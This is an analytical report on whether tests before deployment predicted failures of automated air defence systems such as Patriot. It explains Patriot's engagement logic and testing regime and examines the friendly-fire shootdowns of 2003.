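# Predicting failures of automated air defence and targeting systems from pre-deployment tests

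## How an automatic engagement works and what it means to predict its failure

Automated air defence systems detect aircraft and missiles by radar, identify which are threats, and can fire at them with little or no human action. Three well-known American systems are Patriot, Aegis and Phalanx. Patriot is a truck-mounted missile battery that the Army uses to protect bases and troops. Aegis is the radar and missile-control system of the Navy's cruisers and destroyers. Phalanx is a radar-directed gun that covers the last kilometre or two around a ship, with a land version for bases. All three entered service in the early 1980s, and armed forces still use them in combat. Since then, systems of this type have shot down friendly aircraft, let real attacks through, and fired at things that were not there.

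These weapons went through years of testing, both before and after crews received them. How much of what later went wrong had the tests already shown? Do the investigations that followed help forecast the failures of newer weapons? Answering either question requires knowing what the weapon does in the minute or so before it fires. Patriot is the example here because its crew manual is public.

### From radar echo to explosion

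The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) divides an engagement into nine events, from search to kill assessment. It covers defence against aircraft, and the Army has changed Patriot's software many times since, but the U.S. Army (2020) gives much the same sequence for all its air defence systems.

An engagement starts with detection. Patriot's radar steers its beam electronically across a fixed sector without turning. The crew sets the lowest angle of the search to suit the terrain and can narrow the sector further. If they do, battalion headquarters receives an alert, but the map on its screens still shows the full sector.

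Once the echoes are steady, the software opens a track, a running estimate of where one object is and how it moves. The battery sends the track to headquarters, where a computer compares it with tracks from other batteries. If it matches one, the battery gets back whatever the others have already recorded about the object. If it matches none, the computer opens a new file. When there are more tracks than the computer can hold, it drops the ones it ranks as least threatening.

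The system then classifies and identifies the track. Classification means deciding what kind of object it is, such as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. Identification means deciding whether it is friendly, hostile or unknown. A classification error can cause an identification error. For example, a friendly aircraft misclassified as an incoming ballistic missile is likely to be identified as hostile.

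In the system described in the 1987 manual, the software identifies a track by scoring it. It compares the track's position, speed, radio replies and any jamming with criteria that the crew entered beforehand. For example, a plane gains points for keeping to a safe-passage corridor and loses points for entering a prohibited zone. The software updates the total every few seconds and uses it to label the track. There are three sets of weights, for peacetime, heightened alert and war, so the same flight can get a different label depending on which set is in use.

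The system can automatically engage a track only if both the track's label and the weapons control status allow it. Commanders set this status for each part of the sky. Under "weapons free" the system may automatically engage both hostile and unknown tracks, under "weapons tight" only hostile ones, and under "weapons hold" none. It never automatically engages a track that it has labelled a friend.

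Next the software ranks the threats. The crew has listed the places to defend, with priorities from 1 to 8. (The battery does not count itself among them unless someone enters it.) For each target the computer works out the time left to launch:

time left = time for the target to reach the defended place − flight time of the interceptor

If a jet is 70 seconds from an airfield and the interceptor needs 25, there are 45 seconds left to launch. A negative result means the jet can reach the airfield first. The software re-sorts the queue of targets every second, first by the priority of the place they threaten and then by urgency.

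The firing decision depends on whether the predicted meeting point of missile and target offers a good chance of a kill. In automatic mode, the target must also stay on the display for at least the operator override time, which the crew sets from 0 to 30 seconds, before the system fires. Just before launch, the battery sends one last radio query to the aircraft. A valid encrypted reply cancels the shot. If the query equipment is out of order, the system skips this check and continues.

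After launch, the radar guides the interceptor towards the target. Older Patriot missiles explode near the target, while the newer PAC-3 switches on its own seeker and hits it directly. If the system cannot confirm a kill within a set time, it records a miss and assesses the target again.

People make many of these decisions hours earlier, when they type in corridors, priorities and delays. Two batteries with identical software can therefore treat the same aircraft differently. Strictly speaking, a test result holds only for the settings the testers used.

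### What the control mode changes

Under manual control, a person does most or all of the work of finding, judging and engaging a target. Patriot has no fully manual engagement mode, though an operator can pick a target by hand at any time. Its two modes are semi-automatic and automatic. In semi-automatic mode, the computer queues targets and recommends an order for engaging them, but a person must press a switch for every shot. In automatic mode, the computer works down the queue and fires unless a person stops it.

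In automatic mode the system fires unless the operator intervenes, so a distracted or doubtful operator allows a launch that would not happen in semi-automatic mode. The operator's job also changes from deciding whether to fire to what engineers call supervisory control, which means watching an automated system and stepping in when it errs. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), an account by an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes the automatic mode as mostly all-or-none, with few points at which operators could influence the engagement logic while it ran. They could still halt an engagement or abort a missile in flight if they noticed in time that something was wrong.

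Designers accepted this because there is little time to act. Suppose a ballistic missile closes at 1.5 kilometres per second and the radar gets a firm track at 90 kilometres. Impact is then 60 seconds away. If the interceptor needs 20 seconds, 40 remain for everything else, and an override time of 30 seconds would use up most of that. With several missiles in the air at once, a crew could not work through the steps by hand. Even Hawley, who was no enthusiast for automation, judged ballistic missile engagements too complex and too short for direct human control.

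An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told Hawley that the mode's logic was adapted from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where hardly anything friendly flies. Patriot works lower down, among many friendly aircraft, and Hawley thought mistakes of classification and identification were much more likely there.

Sources conflict on whether the Army meant crews to use Patriot's automatic mode. Hawley recalled that when Patriot entered service in 1984, the guidance was not to use it. The U.S. Army manual of 1987 names automatic as the preferred mode, "because of the anticipated intensity of future conflicts". The guidance may have changed, or different offices may have held different views; Hawley mentions a school of thought in the Army that favoured automatic. The manual is better evidence for 1987, since Hawley wrote three decades later. It left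 the choice to each unit's standing procedures, so the use of automatic mode could vary between units, and no single test could settle how Patriot would perform in it.

### Asking the aircraft, and asking the neighbours

A radar echo does not show whether an object is friendly or hostile. Two other sources of information help to determine this, and both can fail without anyone in the battery noticing.

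The first is IFF (identification friend or foe). The battery sends a coded radio query towards the track, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft should answer. In Mode 4, the encrypted military version that Patriot used for decades, a correct answer is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly. The lack of a valid reply is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, it may hold the wrong day's code, or the reply may arrive garbled. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the Iraq war of 2003, and that the same weakness had already appeared in many training exercises.

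The other source is data links, radio channels over which computers exchange tracks so that one unit can use what another has seen. The best known is Link 16, a jam-resistant network that aircraft, ships and ground units share. According to *Patriot Air Defense System*, a chapter of an Army handbook, a battalion headquarters could connect to Link 16, but its batteries could use only Patriot's own internal link. A battery's computer could therefore receive data from a radar plane only through headquarters. The Defense Science Board concluded that a battery could be "very much alone" on the battlefield.

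Even when the link works, the computer must correctly match tracks from different batteries. If one battery has entered its own position or heading slightly wrong, its track of an airliner may not line up with its neighbour's. The computer then opens a second file for the same airliner, without the history that marked the first as friendly.

### Three kinds of failure

It helps to sort failures by what the system and its crew got wrong first, because the damage can mislead.

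One kind of failure is engaging a real object that should not be a target. When the object belongs to one's own side or an ally, soldiers call the attack fratricide. A US Navy ship shot down a Navy F/A-18 in this way, and Seck (2025), in *Five minutes of chaos*, reported that the investigation pointed to rushed training and failed equipment. Sprenger (2024), in *Allies probe accidental targeting of US drone by German navy frigate*, reported that a German frigate in the Red Sea fired two interceptors at an American MQ-9 drone and that both missed. This still counts as a failure because the frigate fired at the wrong target.

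The opposite failure is not engaging a real threat. The radar may never detect the attacker, the software may drop its track, or someone may mistake it for a friendly. *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cites preliminary reports of such a mistake in the attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan. Reports from the first day after an attack are weak evidence, so the case illustrates this failure but proves little about its cause.

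The remaining kind of failure is firing or aiming with no valid target, because the track is false. According to Hawley, one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 began this way. Electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the interceptor hit a Navy F-18 instead. Classified by its victim, the shootdown was a fratricide, but testing for its cause requires many radars transmitting close together. Tests for wrong engagements need friendly aircraft in the sky, and tests for missed threats need realistic attackers.

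Reducing one of the first two kinds of failure can make the other more likely. A long override time or a wide "weapons hold" zone protects friendly pilots but also gives an attacker more time or space.

Some accidents do not fit this account. In *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*, Lewis, Duitsman and Lair (2026) studied an explosion that damaged homes on 9 March 2026. From video and photographs, they judged with moderate-to-high confidence that a US-operated Patriot interceptor had passed over the neighbourhood at the time of the explosion. They also believed that the interceptor caused most of the damage by exploding at low altitude. If it was chasing a real drone, the choice of target was right, and the missile caused harm because of where it exploded.

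### Three grades of prediction

People often say after an accident that the tests had predicted it. This can mean at least three things, and a hypothetical case shows how much they differ.

Suppose an army tests a new battery with 200 passes by friendly jets, half in level flight and half in steep dives. The software classifies a jet as an incoming missile on four passes, all of them dives.

Testers who report only that the software can mistake a friendly jet for a missile have predicted the type of failure but not how often it will happen. That is enough to start work on a fix, but a commander still won't know whether to expect such a mistake every week or once in the life of the weapon.

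Predicting the rate of mistakes requires an estimate of how aircraft will fly in wartime. The test rate was four in 200, or 2 per cent, but it depends on the testers' mix of flying. Among dives the rate was 4 per cent. If only one wartime pass in a thousand is a steep dive, the estimate falls to one mistake in 25,000 passes, though it is uncertain because it rests on just four mistakes. That rate may still be unsafe if there are enough passes. The Defense Science Board counted 41,000 coalition flights and some 60 Patriot fire units in the Iraq war of 2003, and put the possible sightings of friendly aircraft in the millions.

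Predicting the circumstances of a failure means saying when and where it will happen. Suppose the engineers replay the recordings and find that each jet was diving straight at the radar while its own body blocked the transponder's reply. They warn that the battery may fire on friendly jets wherever a landing route passes over it. Months later an air base opens such a route, a pilot dives to avoid ground fire, and the battery, in automatic mode, shoots him down. With that warning, the commander could have moved the route or put a "weapons hold" zone over it, instead of having to choose between accepting the risk and giving up automatic mode, as he would if he knew only the failure rate.

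The grades do not have to come in that order. Engineers can name the circumstances precisely without knowing how often pilots will meet them. At any grade, a prediction has to be made before the failure. If the engineers replay those recordings only after the shootdown, they have not predicted it, even though the recordings already contained the information they needed.

In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper warning the Army about its reliance on Patriot's automatic mode. More than a decade later, a technical specialist from the inquiry into the 2003 shootdowns, who already knew the outcome, told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". By Hawley's own description, it applied general research on people and automation to air defence. It predicted the type of failure well, but nothing in his account suggests that it gave a rate or named the circumstances.

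A fault that causes a failure in combat may have been one that no reasonable test would have revealed, one that a test would have revealed but nobody ran, or one that testers found and recorded but that was not corrected before the weapon was used. For each failure described below, the question is which of these was the case.

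## What each kind of test can and cannot show

A new air defence system goes through a long sequence of tests. Early tests are cheap and artificial, so engineers can repeat them thousands of times. Later tests are more realistic, but so expensive that testers may run only a few a year.

The United States tests weapons in two stages. Developmental tests take place during design, to find faults and check whether the system meets its specifications. Operational tests come later, with ordinary military crews under conditions meant to resemble combat. Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which governs the armed forces, bars the manufacturer's employees from helping to run operational tests of major weapons, except in jobs they would also do in war. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees these tests and reports on them every year.

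The table lists the main kinds of test. Its last column uses the three kinds of failure described earlier: wrong engagements, missed threats and false tracks. The numbers of trials are rough orders of magnitude.

| Test | What goes in | What testers record | Affordable trials | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and component tests | Invented or recorded inputs to one part | Whether the output meets the specification | Thousands or more | Coding and hardware faults behind any of the three, if someone thought of the case |
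| Simulation | Mathematical models of radar, target and interceptor | Predicted tracks, decisions and hits | Thousands to millions | All three, if the models include the cause |
| Hardware-in-the-loop tests | Artificial signals fed to real equipment | Labels, firing decisions, operators' actions | Tens to hundreds | Missed threats; wrong engagements if the signals include realistic friendly aircraft |
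| Tracking exercises | Live aircraft and simulated missiles | Real tracks, radio replies, decisions up to launch | Tens to hundreds of passes | Wrong engagements and missed threats; false tracks if other radars are transmitting |
| Live intercepts | Real missiles and target drones or rockets | Flight path, miss distance, damage | A handful to a dozen flights a year | Missed threats, and interceptors that fail after launch |
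| Operational tests | Ordinary crews, using several of the methods above | Performance of crew and equipment together | About one per major upgrade | Depends on the methods used, but includes crew mistakes |

### Tests without a live missile

In a software test, engineers feed inputs to part of the program and compare the output with the specification. Suppose the specification classifies anything that falls steeply at more than 400 metres per second as a missile. A test can confirm that the code follows this rule. But the code will also pass if it classifies a friendly jet in a fast dive as a missile, because the mistake is in the rule.

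A simulation models the whole engagement on a computer. Engineers can vary the target's speed and direction over thousands of runs and look for combinations in which the defence fails. They need simulation because, as DOT&E noted in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), live tests of every combat scenario are not feasible.

Hardware-in-the-loop tests use the weapon's real computers and consoles but replace the radar echoes with artificial signals. Soldiers can face a simulated raid by dozens of missiles, which would cost far too much to stage with real ones. Testers can also add friendly aircraft, but what they learn about identification depends on the simulator. *Patriot/MEADS*, an entry in DOT&E's 2010 annual report, recommended upgrading Patriot's hardware-in-the-loop equipment to model jamming and IFF, and listed this among the recommendations that the Army had yet to carry out. The item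 was still open in DOT&E's 2012 entry, *Patriot*. Without a model of IFF, testers could not use the equipment to study what happens when a friendly pilot's reply fails to arrive.

Tracking exercises suit that question best. Real aircraft fly past, returning real radar echoes and radio replies, and the battery goes through every step short of launch. Because it fires no missiles, friendly pilots can safely fly in its sector. Testers can also bring in other units' radars and data links, whose interference may produce false tracks.

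Aircraft for these tests are hard to get. DOT&E reported in 2026 that the Army no longer had its own fighters for testing how well its air defences track and identify targets, and needed to borrow them from the other services. One way around this is to join a large training exercise, and in both 2010 and 2012 DOT&E was still urging the Army to test Patriot in joint and coalition exercises. But training usually takes priority over testing. In the *Executive Summary* of its fiscal 2024 report, DOT&E complained of missing data from tests that had been given lower priority than an exercise or daily operations.

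### Why live fire says little about friendly aircraft

A live intercept test uses up at least one missile and usually a target, so there are few of them. For fiscal 2012, DOT&E listed seven American flight tests of Patriot, with 12 targets in total, and five tests for a foreign customer, with 8 targets. The Army tries to reuse targets. In December 2009 it set three interceptors to pass wide of a cruise missile target and explode late, so that the battery could engage the same target again.

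Only live-fire tests show whether the missile leaves the launcher, steers correctly and destroys what it hits. But all 20 targets in the 2012 tests represented hostile missiles or aircraft, so a battery that fired at everything would have done as well as one that could tell friendly aircraft from hostile targets.

Live fire helps to estimate P(engage | threat), the probability that the system engages an object given that it is a threat. The risk of fratricide depends on P(engage | friend), the probability that the system engages an object given that it is friendly. A test without friendly aircraft includes no trials of this second case, however many threats the system intercepts.

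Safety is the main reason for the gap. Range officers clear the area before a launch because a live interceptor might hit a piloted aircraft. They could send up a drone with a friendly transponder, but each trial would risk an expensive aircraft to test what a tracking exercise can test without a missile.

A cleared range also lacks much of what confuses air defences in war, such as airliners and the radars of neighbouring batteries. DOT&E wrote in 2026 that test ranges needed more radio emitters, of more kinds, to reproduce a crowded battlefield. A live-fire test on a quiet range would probably not have produced a false track like the one Hawley described in the F-18 shootdown of 2003.

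Live fire is a better guide to missed threats, provided the targets behave like real threats. The Navy's supersonic target drone, the GQM-163, cannot yet make the evasive manoeuvres and steep dives of some anti-ship missiles, so a ship that hits the drone every time could still fail to stop those missiles.

### The phases of one Patriot test

An operational test combines several of these methods. In 2012 the Army ran one for Post-Deployment Build 7, a software upgrade for Patriot. It was a "limited user test", which is smaller than the full operational test of a new weapon. Developmental testing ran from July 2011 to March 2012 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico and included four flight tests. The operational test began there on 31 May 2012 and had three phases.

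In the hardware-in-the-loop phase, soldiers faced simulated attacks. The plan called for equal numbers of runs with and without a simulated version of a new interceptor, which would let testers compare the two.

The sustained operations phase kept the unit working for longer. Such a phase gives testers data on breakdowns and repairs that short simulated attacks do not.

For the missile flight phase in August, the Army merged three flight tests into one. It planned to launch two ballistic missile targets and a cruise missile target, with two interceptors available for each. The battery had to find the cruise missile among the debris of the ballistic missiles. The crews were not supposed to know when the targets would launch.

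DOT&E described no phase that covered the whole process of recognising a friendly aircraft. The simulators lacked a model of IFF, and the flight phase had only hostile targets. DOT&E also criticised the lack of a robust "interoperability event", a test of how Patriot works with other forces' equipment and networks. A battery could therefore have passed all three phases despite a serious weakness in identifying friendly aircraft.

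The previous operational test, of version 6.5 in 2009 and 2010, had been smaller still. Because the software had changed less than expected, DOT&E let the Army leave out the sustained operations phase and an interoperability phase, and replace seven planned flight tests with four. A smaller software change is a reasonable argument for testing less for new bugs, but a weaker one for testing less for old faults or faults that appear only when the surroundings change.

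The version 6.5 test brought one improvement. For the first time in an operational test of Patriot, the Army linked two hardware-in-the-loop systems, so that battalion headquarters saw the combined tracks of two batteries. With only one system, testers could not see whether headquarters would mistake one aircraft for two.

### How engineers validate a simulation

Simulations can fill some of these gaps, but only if their results are accurate. Engineers first verify a simulation by checking that the program does what its designers intended. They then validate it by comparing its predictions with physical tests. Finally, an official accredits it for a particular use, so a simulation accredited for missile flight may not be good enough for studying identification.

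Validation is most convincing when engineers predict the result of a flight test beforehand. They do this by simulating the planned shot many times. Suppose the interceptor passes within 4 metres of the target in 95 per cent of the runs. If the real interceptor passes at 3 metres, the result is consistent with the simulation, though a single flight is weak support. If it passes at 12 metres, either something unusual happened or the model is wrong. After a Patriot flight test in November 2011, testers found that one interceptor's first turn did not match the simulations, and had to look for the cause.

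If the simulation closely matches several flight tests, engineers can trust it for conditions between those they have flown. If it was right for targets at 1 and 1.5 kilometres per second, its prediction for 1.2 is fairly safe. It could be wrong at 3 kilometres per second, where effects that hardly matter at lower speeds may become important.

Speed is also only one of many conditions. Ten conditions with two settings each, such as jamming on or off, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and a dozen flights can cover only about 1 per cent of them. DOT&E recommends design of experiments, a statistical method for choosing the most informative trials. It works well if the conditions act more or less independently, but it can still miss a failure that occurs only when four or five of them combine.

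For some threats, engineers have had no physical test to compare their models with. In 2010 DOT&E could not determine how well Patriot would perform against missiles that home in on its radar, because nobody had data on how well its interceptors destroy such missiles. Two years later the Army had still not flown a test against such a target to validate its models.

If engineers validate a simulation only against live intercepts, which all involve threats, it can match every flight and still be wrong about friendly aircraft. To check how it models friendly aircraft, they need recordings of friendly flights, from tracking exercises or from batteries in service, with the garbled and missing radio replies left in.

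In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because neither provided enough resources to validate the simulations.

### What DOT&E can and cannot stop

Congress created DOT&E in 1983. Senator Warren's office (2026) traced the decision partly to test failures of the Sergeant York, an Army air defence gun.

By law the Director is independent of the officials who buy weapons, and his only responsibility for developmental tests is to give advice. An operational test of a major weapon cannot start until he has approved the plan in writing. He can send observers and see all the data, including data used to validate simulations. A major weapon must complete an operational test, and a simulation alone does not count as one.

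After the test, the Director reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress, and must give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Suitability includes reliability and training.

By law, the Pentagon cannot take a major weapon beyond low-rate initial production, the small first batches, until Congress has received this report, whatever its conclusion. DOT&E only advises. Other officials decide whether to buy the weapon and send it to troops, and they can do so even if DOT&E has judged it ineffective.

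Sometimes the Pentagon puts a weapon into use, or starts buying it, before that point. DOT&E must then submit an early fielding report as soon as practicable after the decision. These reports often rest on little testing. In 10 of its 28 evaluations in fiscal 2025, DOT&E lacked the data for a full assessment because testing was at an early stage. If an early fielding report doesn't warn about friendly aircraft, that is weak evidence that they are safe.

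Many newer weapons take a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, where DOT&E oversees much less. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), only 15 of roughly 110 such efforts were on DOT&E's oversight list in February 2026.

### The staff cuts of 2025

In *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), a memo dated 27 May, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth limited DOT&E to 30 civilians, at most one of them a senior executive, and 15 military personnel. He also ended contractor support within a week. Hegseth wrote that the office had redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

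Counts of the staff before the cuts differ. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the cuts. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quoted GAO's figure of 126 authorised civilian positions, 106 of them filled. But the positions in a table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89, and a defence official told DefenseScoop there had been 82 civilians. On any of these counts, the memo removed more than three-fifths of the civilian staff. Some positions later came back, and GAO's table lists 45 for January 2026, but land warfare had 5, down from 19 before the cuts.

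The remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, or had programmes in fields they did not know well. For about two months they also had trouble getting test data, because a contractor managed it. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortcomings. These staff have a stake in the office, and they were predicting missed faults rather than counting them, but few others are as well placed to judge.

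DOT&E submitted its next annual report on 13 March 2026, six weeks after the legal deadline. Its figures for fiscal 2025 are below, alongside those of the year before.

| | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
| Test strategies approved | 24 | 28 |
| Test plans approved | 65 | 87 |
| Reports published | 47 | 43 |
| Evaluations in which testing was adequate | 18 of 28 | 16 of 26 |
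| Systems judged effective, of those assessed | 7 of 13 | 4 of 11 |

The office approved more plans than in the previous year and published nearly as many reports. But about two-thirds of fiscal 2025, which ended on 30 September, came before the cuts, and the number of approvals does not show how closely anyone read the plans. The cuts are only part of the reason the oversight list is shorter, since DOT&E also merged some entries and dropped cancelled programmes. The low share of effective systems may be due to chance. The share was 53 per cent over the previous nine years, and at that rate a group of 11 would contain four or fewer effective systems about one time in five. The report for fiscal 2026 will be the first to cover a full year with the smaller staff.

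The public may have trouble reading DOT&E's annual reports, which make up much of the public record of what testers knew about Patriot and Aegis before a failure. On 30 July 2026 DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of these reports from its website, according to POGO, a group that monitors the federal government. The Pentagon said it did this for operational security. In mid-August POGO found that the files were still online for anyone who knew their addresses, and archived them.

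## Patriot's target classification: the tests of the 1990s and the shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had classified the jet as an incoming missile. Between the two shootdowns, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that was tracking it.

Journalists and former officials soon said that warning signs had appeared in tests for a decade. Much of the evidence they cited became public only after the war. To judge their claim fairly, one has to separate what testers and officials had found by March 2003, including what they kept secret, from what investigators worked out afterwards.

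### The record before the war

Patriot did not fire on any allied aircraft in the Gulf War of 1991, but this is weak evidence of how well it could identify them, because commanders gave its crews little freedom to shoot at aircraft. UPI (2003) reported that the batteries were on "weapons hold" and linked this caution to Green Flag, a 1988 exercise with jammed radios and IFF. The Defense Science Board (1996) gave the status as "weapons tight" and added that friendly fire from the ground could have become a serious problem if Iraqi jets had forced commanders to loosen the rules.

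In the early 1990s the services ran the JADO/JEZ tests (Joint Air Defense Operations/Joint Engagement Zone), in which fighters and ground-based missiles such as Patriot engaged targets in the same airspace. According to the Board's 1996 report, the tests produced "very high 'fratricide' levels", above 30 per cent in some cases.

After the war, CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* quoted that phrase as a finding about Patriot. The original was about a whole force of fighters and missiles, and the Board did not say how many of the mistaken shots were Patriot's or what the 30 per cent was a share of. It thought the levels were too high to take seriously in absolute terms, and blamed them on a complex way of fighting that nobody had practised enough. The tests are good evidence that a joint force could easily shoot at its own aircraft, but they don't give a failure rate for Patriot. The Board also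 did not mention software mistaking a jet for a missile.

Officials already knew some of the reasons friendly aircraft were hard to recognise. Philip Coyle, who headed DOT&E from 1994 to 2001, wrote in 1995 that weapons differed in their message formats and methods of matching tracks, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*. That September the services held the first of a planned series of annual exercises on the problem. Stone's *All Service Combat Identification Evaluation Team* describes how Patriot batteries and Aegis cruisers sorted friendly from opposing jets over the Gulf of Mexico while exchanging data with fighters and radar planes. The Defense Science Board found the debriefings very good at exposing identification problems and their causes, but thought the exercise too small for its aims.

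The Board also heard conflicting accounts of how well Mark XII, the IFF system that includes Mode 4, worked in the field, and asked for a thorough evaluation. The four services had decided in January 1995 to improve Mark XII only in small steps. The alternatives would have cost an estimated $3.5 billion and, in the services' view, would have made only a marginal difference in combat. The Board agreed that major improvements could wait. It concluded that overall there was "no crisis" in combat identification and advised against extraordinary action, although critics later quoted its report as a warning.

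Meanwhile the Army gave Patriot the new function of countering anti-radiation missiles, which threaten the battery itself because they home in on radar transmissions. A software upgrade called Configuration 2 helped it do this. According to DOT&E's *Patriot PAC-3 Missile System*, an entry in its fiscal 1998 report, the Army tested the upgrade in May and June 1996 with a hardware-in-the-loop simulator, field exercises and live missiles. DOT&E called the test successful and mentioned no trouble with friendly aircraft. In May 1998 a radar upgrade meant to improve classification also passed its developmental test.

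Results from joint exercises were worse. CBS News reported that the military later confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002, in which Patriots used simulated missiles. In one exercise, a Patriot would have shot down four F-16s flying in formation if its missiles had been real. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* quotes a military spokesperson who said that Patriot targeted friendly aircraft twice in March 2000 and made "simulated, unintended engagements of friendly forces" in April 2002. An error rate cannot be calculated without the number of friendly flights that passed safely.

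Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, came closest to documenting the fault behind the shootdowns. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to the soldiers who use it.) After the war, he and his colleagues reviewed Patriot test reports going back to the 1980s. He wrote that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic was prone to misclassifying tracks. Software upgrades had not fully fixed the problem, and operator training and procedures did not cover it. The Army had assumed, without testing it, that operators would make up for the errors. Hawley did not give an error rate for these tests or say which flight paths had caused the errors.

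The last tests before the war concentrated on hitting targets. Coyle told CBS News that preventing friendly fire had never received the same money or priority. The Missile Defense Agency's *Patriot PAC-3 Operational Test* (2002) describes a test in which a battery fired three interceptors at drones and two of the interceptors missed. In DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to the fiscal 2003 report, the Pentagon's test director singled out the Army's failure to show, in the new PAC-3's operational test, that it could fire interceptors in quick succession, its standard method against ballistic missiles.

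### The Tornado taken for an anti-radiation missile

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair of aircraft returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot missile hit it at about 18,000 feet. Both crew members died instantly. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry had access to the aircraft's data recorder, its wreckage and statements from American witnesses. The Ministry of Defence published a summary of the board's findings as *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

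The Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their system displayed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track by IFF and got no reply. They launched a missile in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The software recognised missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types in use around the world. The Tornado met these criteria as it began its descent to the base. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

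The Tornado's transponder had almost certainly failed. Ground crew had checked its Mode 4 before engine start, and the navigator had checked the switches in flight. But the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft had responded to any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that might not have shown up in the cockpit.

The battery also had not loaded the IFF codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used, although its Mode 4 equipment worked. The inquiry counted this as a contributory factor. But if the aircraft's transponder had lost power completely, it probably would not have answered in Mode 1 either.

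The battery's communications equipment was also still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose transponder was not working.

The Ministry of Defence did not name the control mode, but it said the crew had about one minute to decide and then launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. The Defense Science Board's 2005 review called Patriot's operating protocol in this war "largely automatic", but did not give the mode for each incident. In either mode, the software had classified the target, and the crew had learned to trust its classifications.

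Sources disagree about how long the crew had to decide. Hawley put it at less than 10 seconds, but he may have counted only the last part of the engagement, and the inquiry had better access to the evidence. The difference matters because the inquiry believed that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, since its flight path was changing. The crew could have waited for a while if they had a minute, but hardly if they had 10 seconds.

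The inquiry found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures, although an early report in Government Executive had said that it apparently missed the zone set aside for returning aircraft. The procedures did not account for where the Patriot batteries were. If they had, the Tornado might have taken a different route.

Pre-war exercises and tests gave warning of this type of failure. Patriot had targeted friendly aircraft in exercises, and operational tests had shown misclassified tracks. These results did not show how often such failures would happen, and no published pre-war finding describes the circumstances, in which a jet with a dead transponder descended towards a battery. But the main facts needed to foresee them were available. The classification criteria and the landing procedures existed before the flight, and the battery knew that its communications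 equipment was missing. A forecaster needed to know only that some transponders would fail, not that this particular one would, which nobody could have known.

A tracking exercise could have combined these conditions cheaply by having jets descend towards a battery with their transponders off. DOT&E mentioned no such trial in its account of the 1996 test. The Tornado's loss therefore seems to have resulted from a known general weakness that the Army had not corrected, in a specific case that a feasible test would probably have revealed.

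The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, and Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. The senior officer who reviewed the findings recommended that every aircraft complete an IFF check with a controller after take-off. He also wanted the Tornado modified so that any IFF failure would trigger a cockpit warning.

### The F-16 that fired on a Patriot radar

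A few days later, an F-16 pilot was warned that a radar was targeting him. Thinking the radar belonged to an Iraqi missile system, he fired a missile at it and hit a Patriot battery. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, told CBS News that the people there thought they were under mortar attack. Nobody was hurt, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

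The control mode is clearer here than in the other incidents. Government Executive reported that the crew had left the battery in automatic mode while they took cover, and that the system had wrongly identified the F-16 as hostile. Nobody was at the console to stop a launch during the override time. The battery did not fire, and neither Government Executive nor CBS News explained why. Neither reported how long the pilot had to decide, whether his aircraft had answered an IFF query, or whether the battery was in contact with its headquarters.

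The exercise of March 2000 had already shown that Patriot could target friendly aircraft. But none of the known pre-war findings covers the risk that a targeted pilot would attack the radar, as this pilot did. A joint exercise could have revealed that risk if the organisers had recorded pilots' simulated shots at friendly radars as well as the batteries' shots at aircraft.

The pre-war findings did not include a rate for such encounters or a description of the circumstances, in which a battery was left unattended in automatic mode. Test crews normally stay at their consoles, so this situation would probably not have arisen in an ordinary operational test. Still, planners could have foreseen that soldiers under attack would take cover, and asked what the battery would do while unattended.

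### The F/A-18 taken for a ballistic missile

On the night of 2 April, two PAC-3 interceptors killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his F/A-18 near Karbala, south of Baghdad. Central Command, which ran the war, at first said he was on a bombing run, according to CBS News' *Patriot Eyed In Downing Of Navy Jet*. Navy officials later told his father that White had finished his mission and was flying back to the carrier Kitty Hawk. White radioed that he could see the missiles, and his father understood that everything was over within about four seconds.

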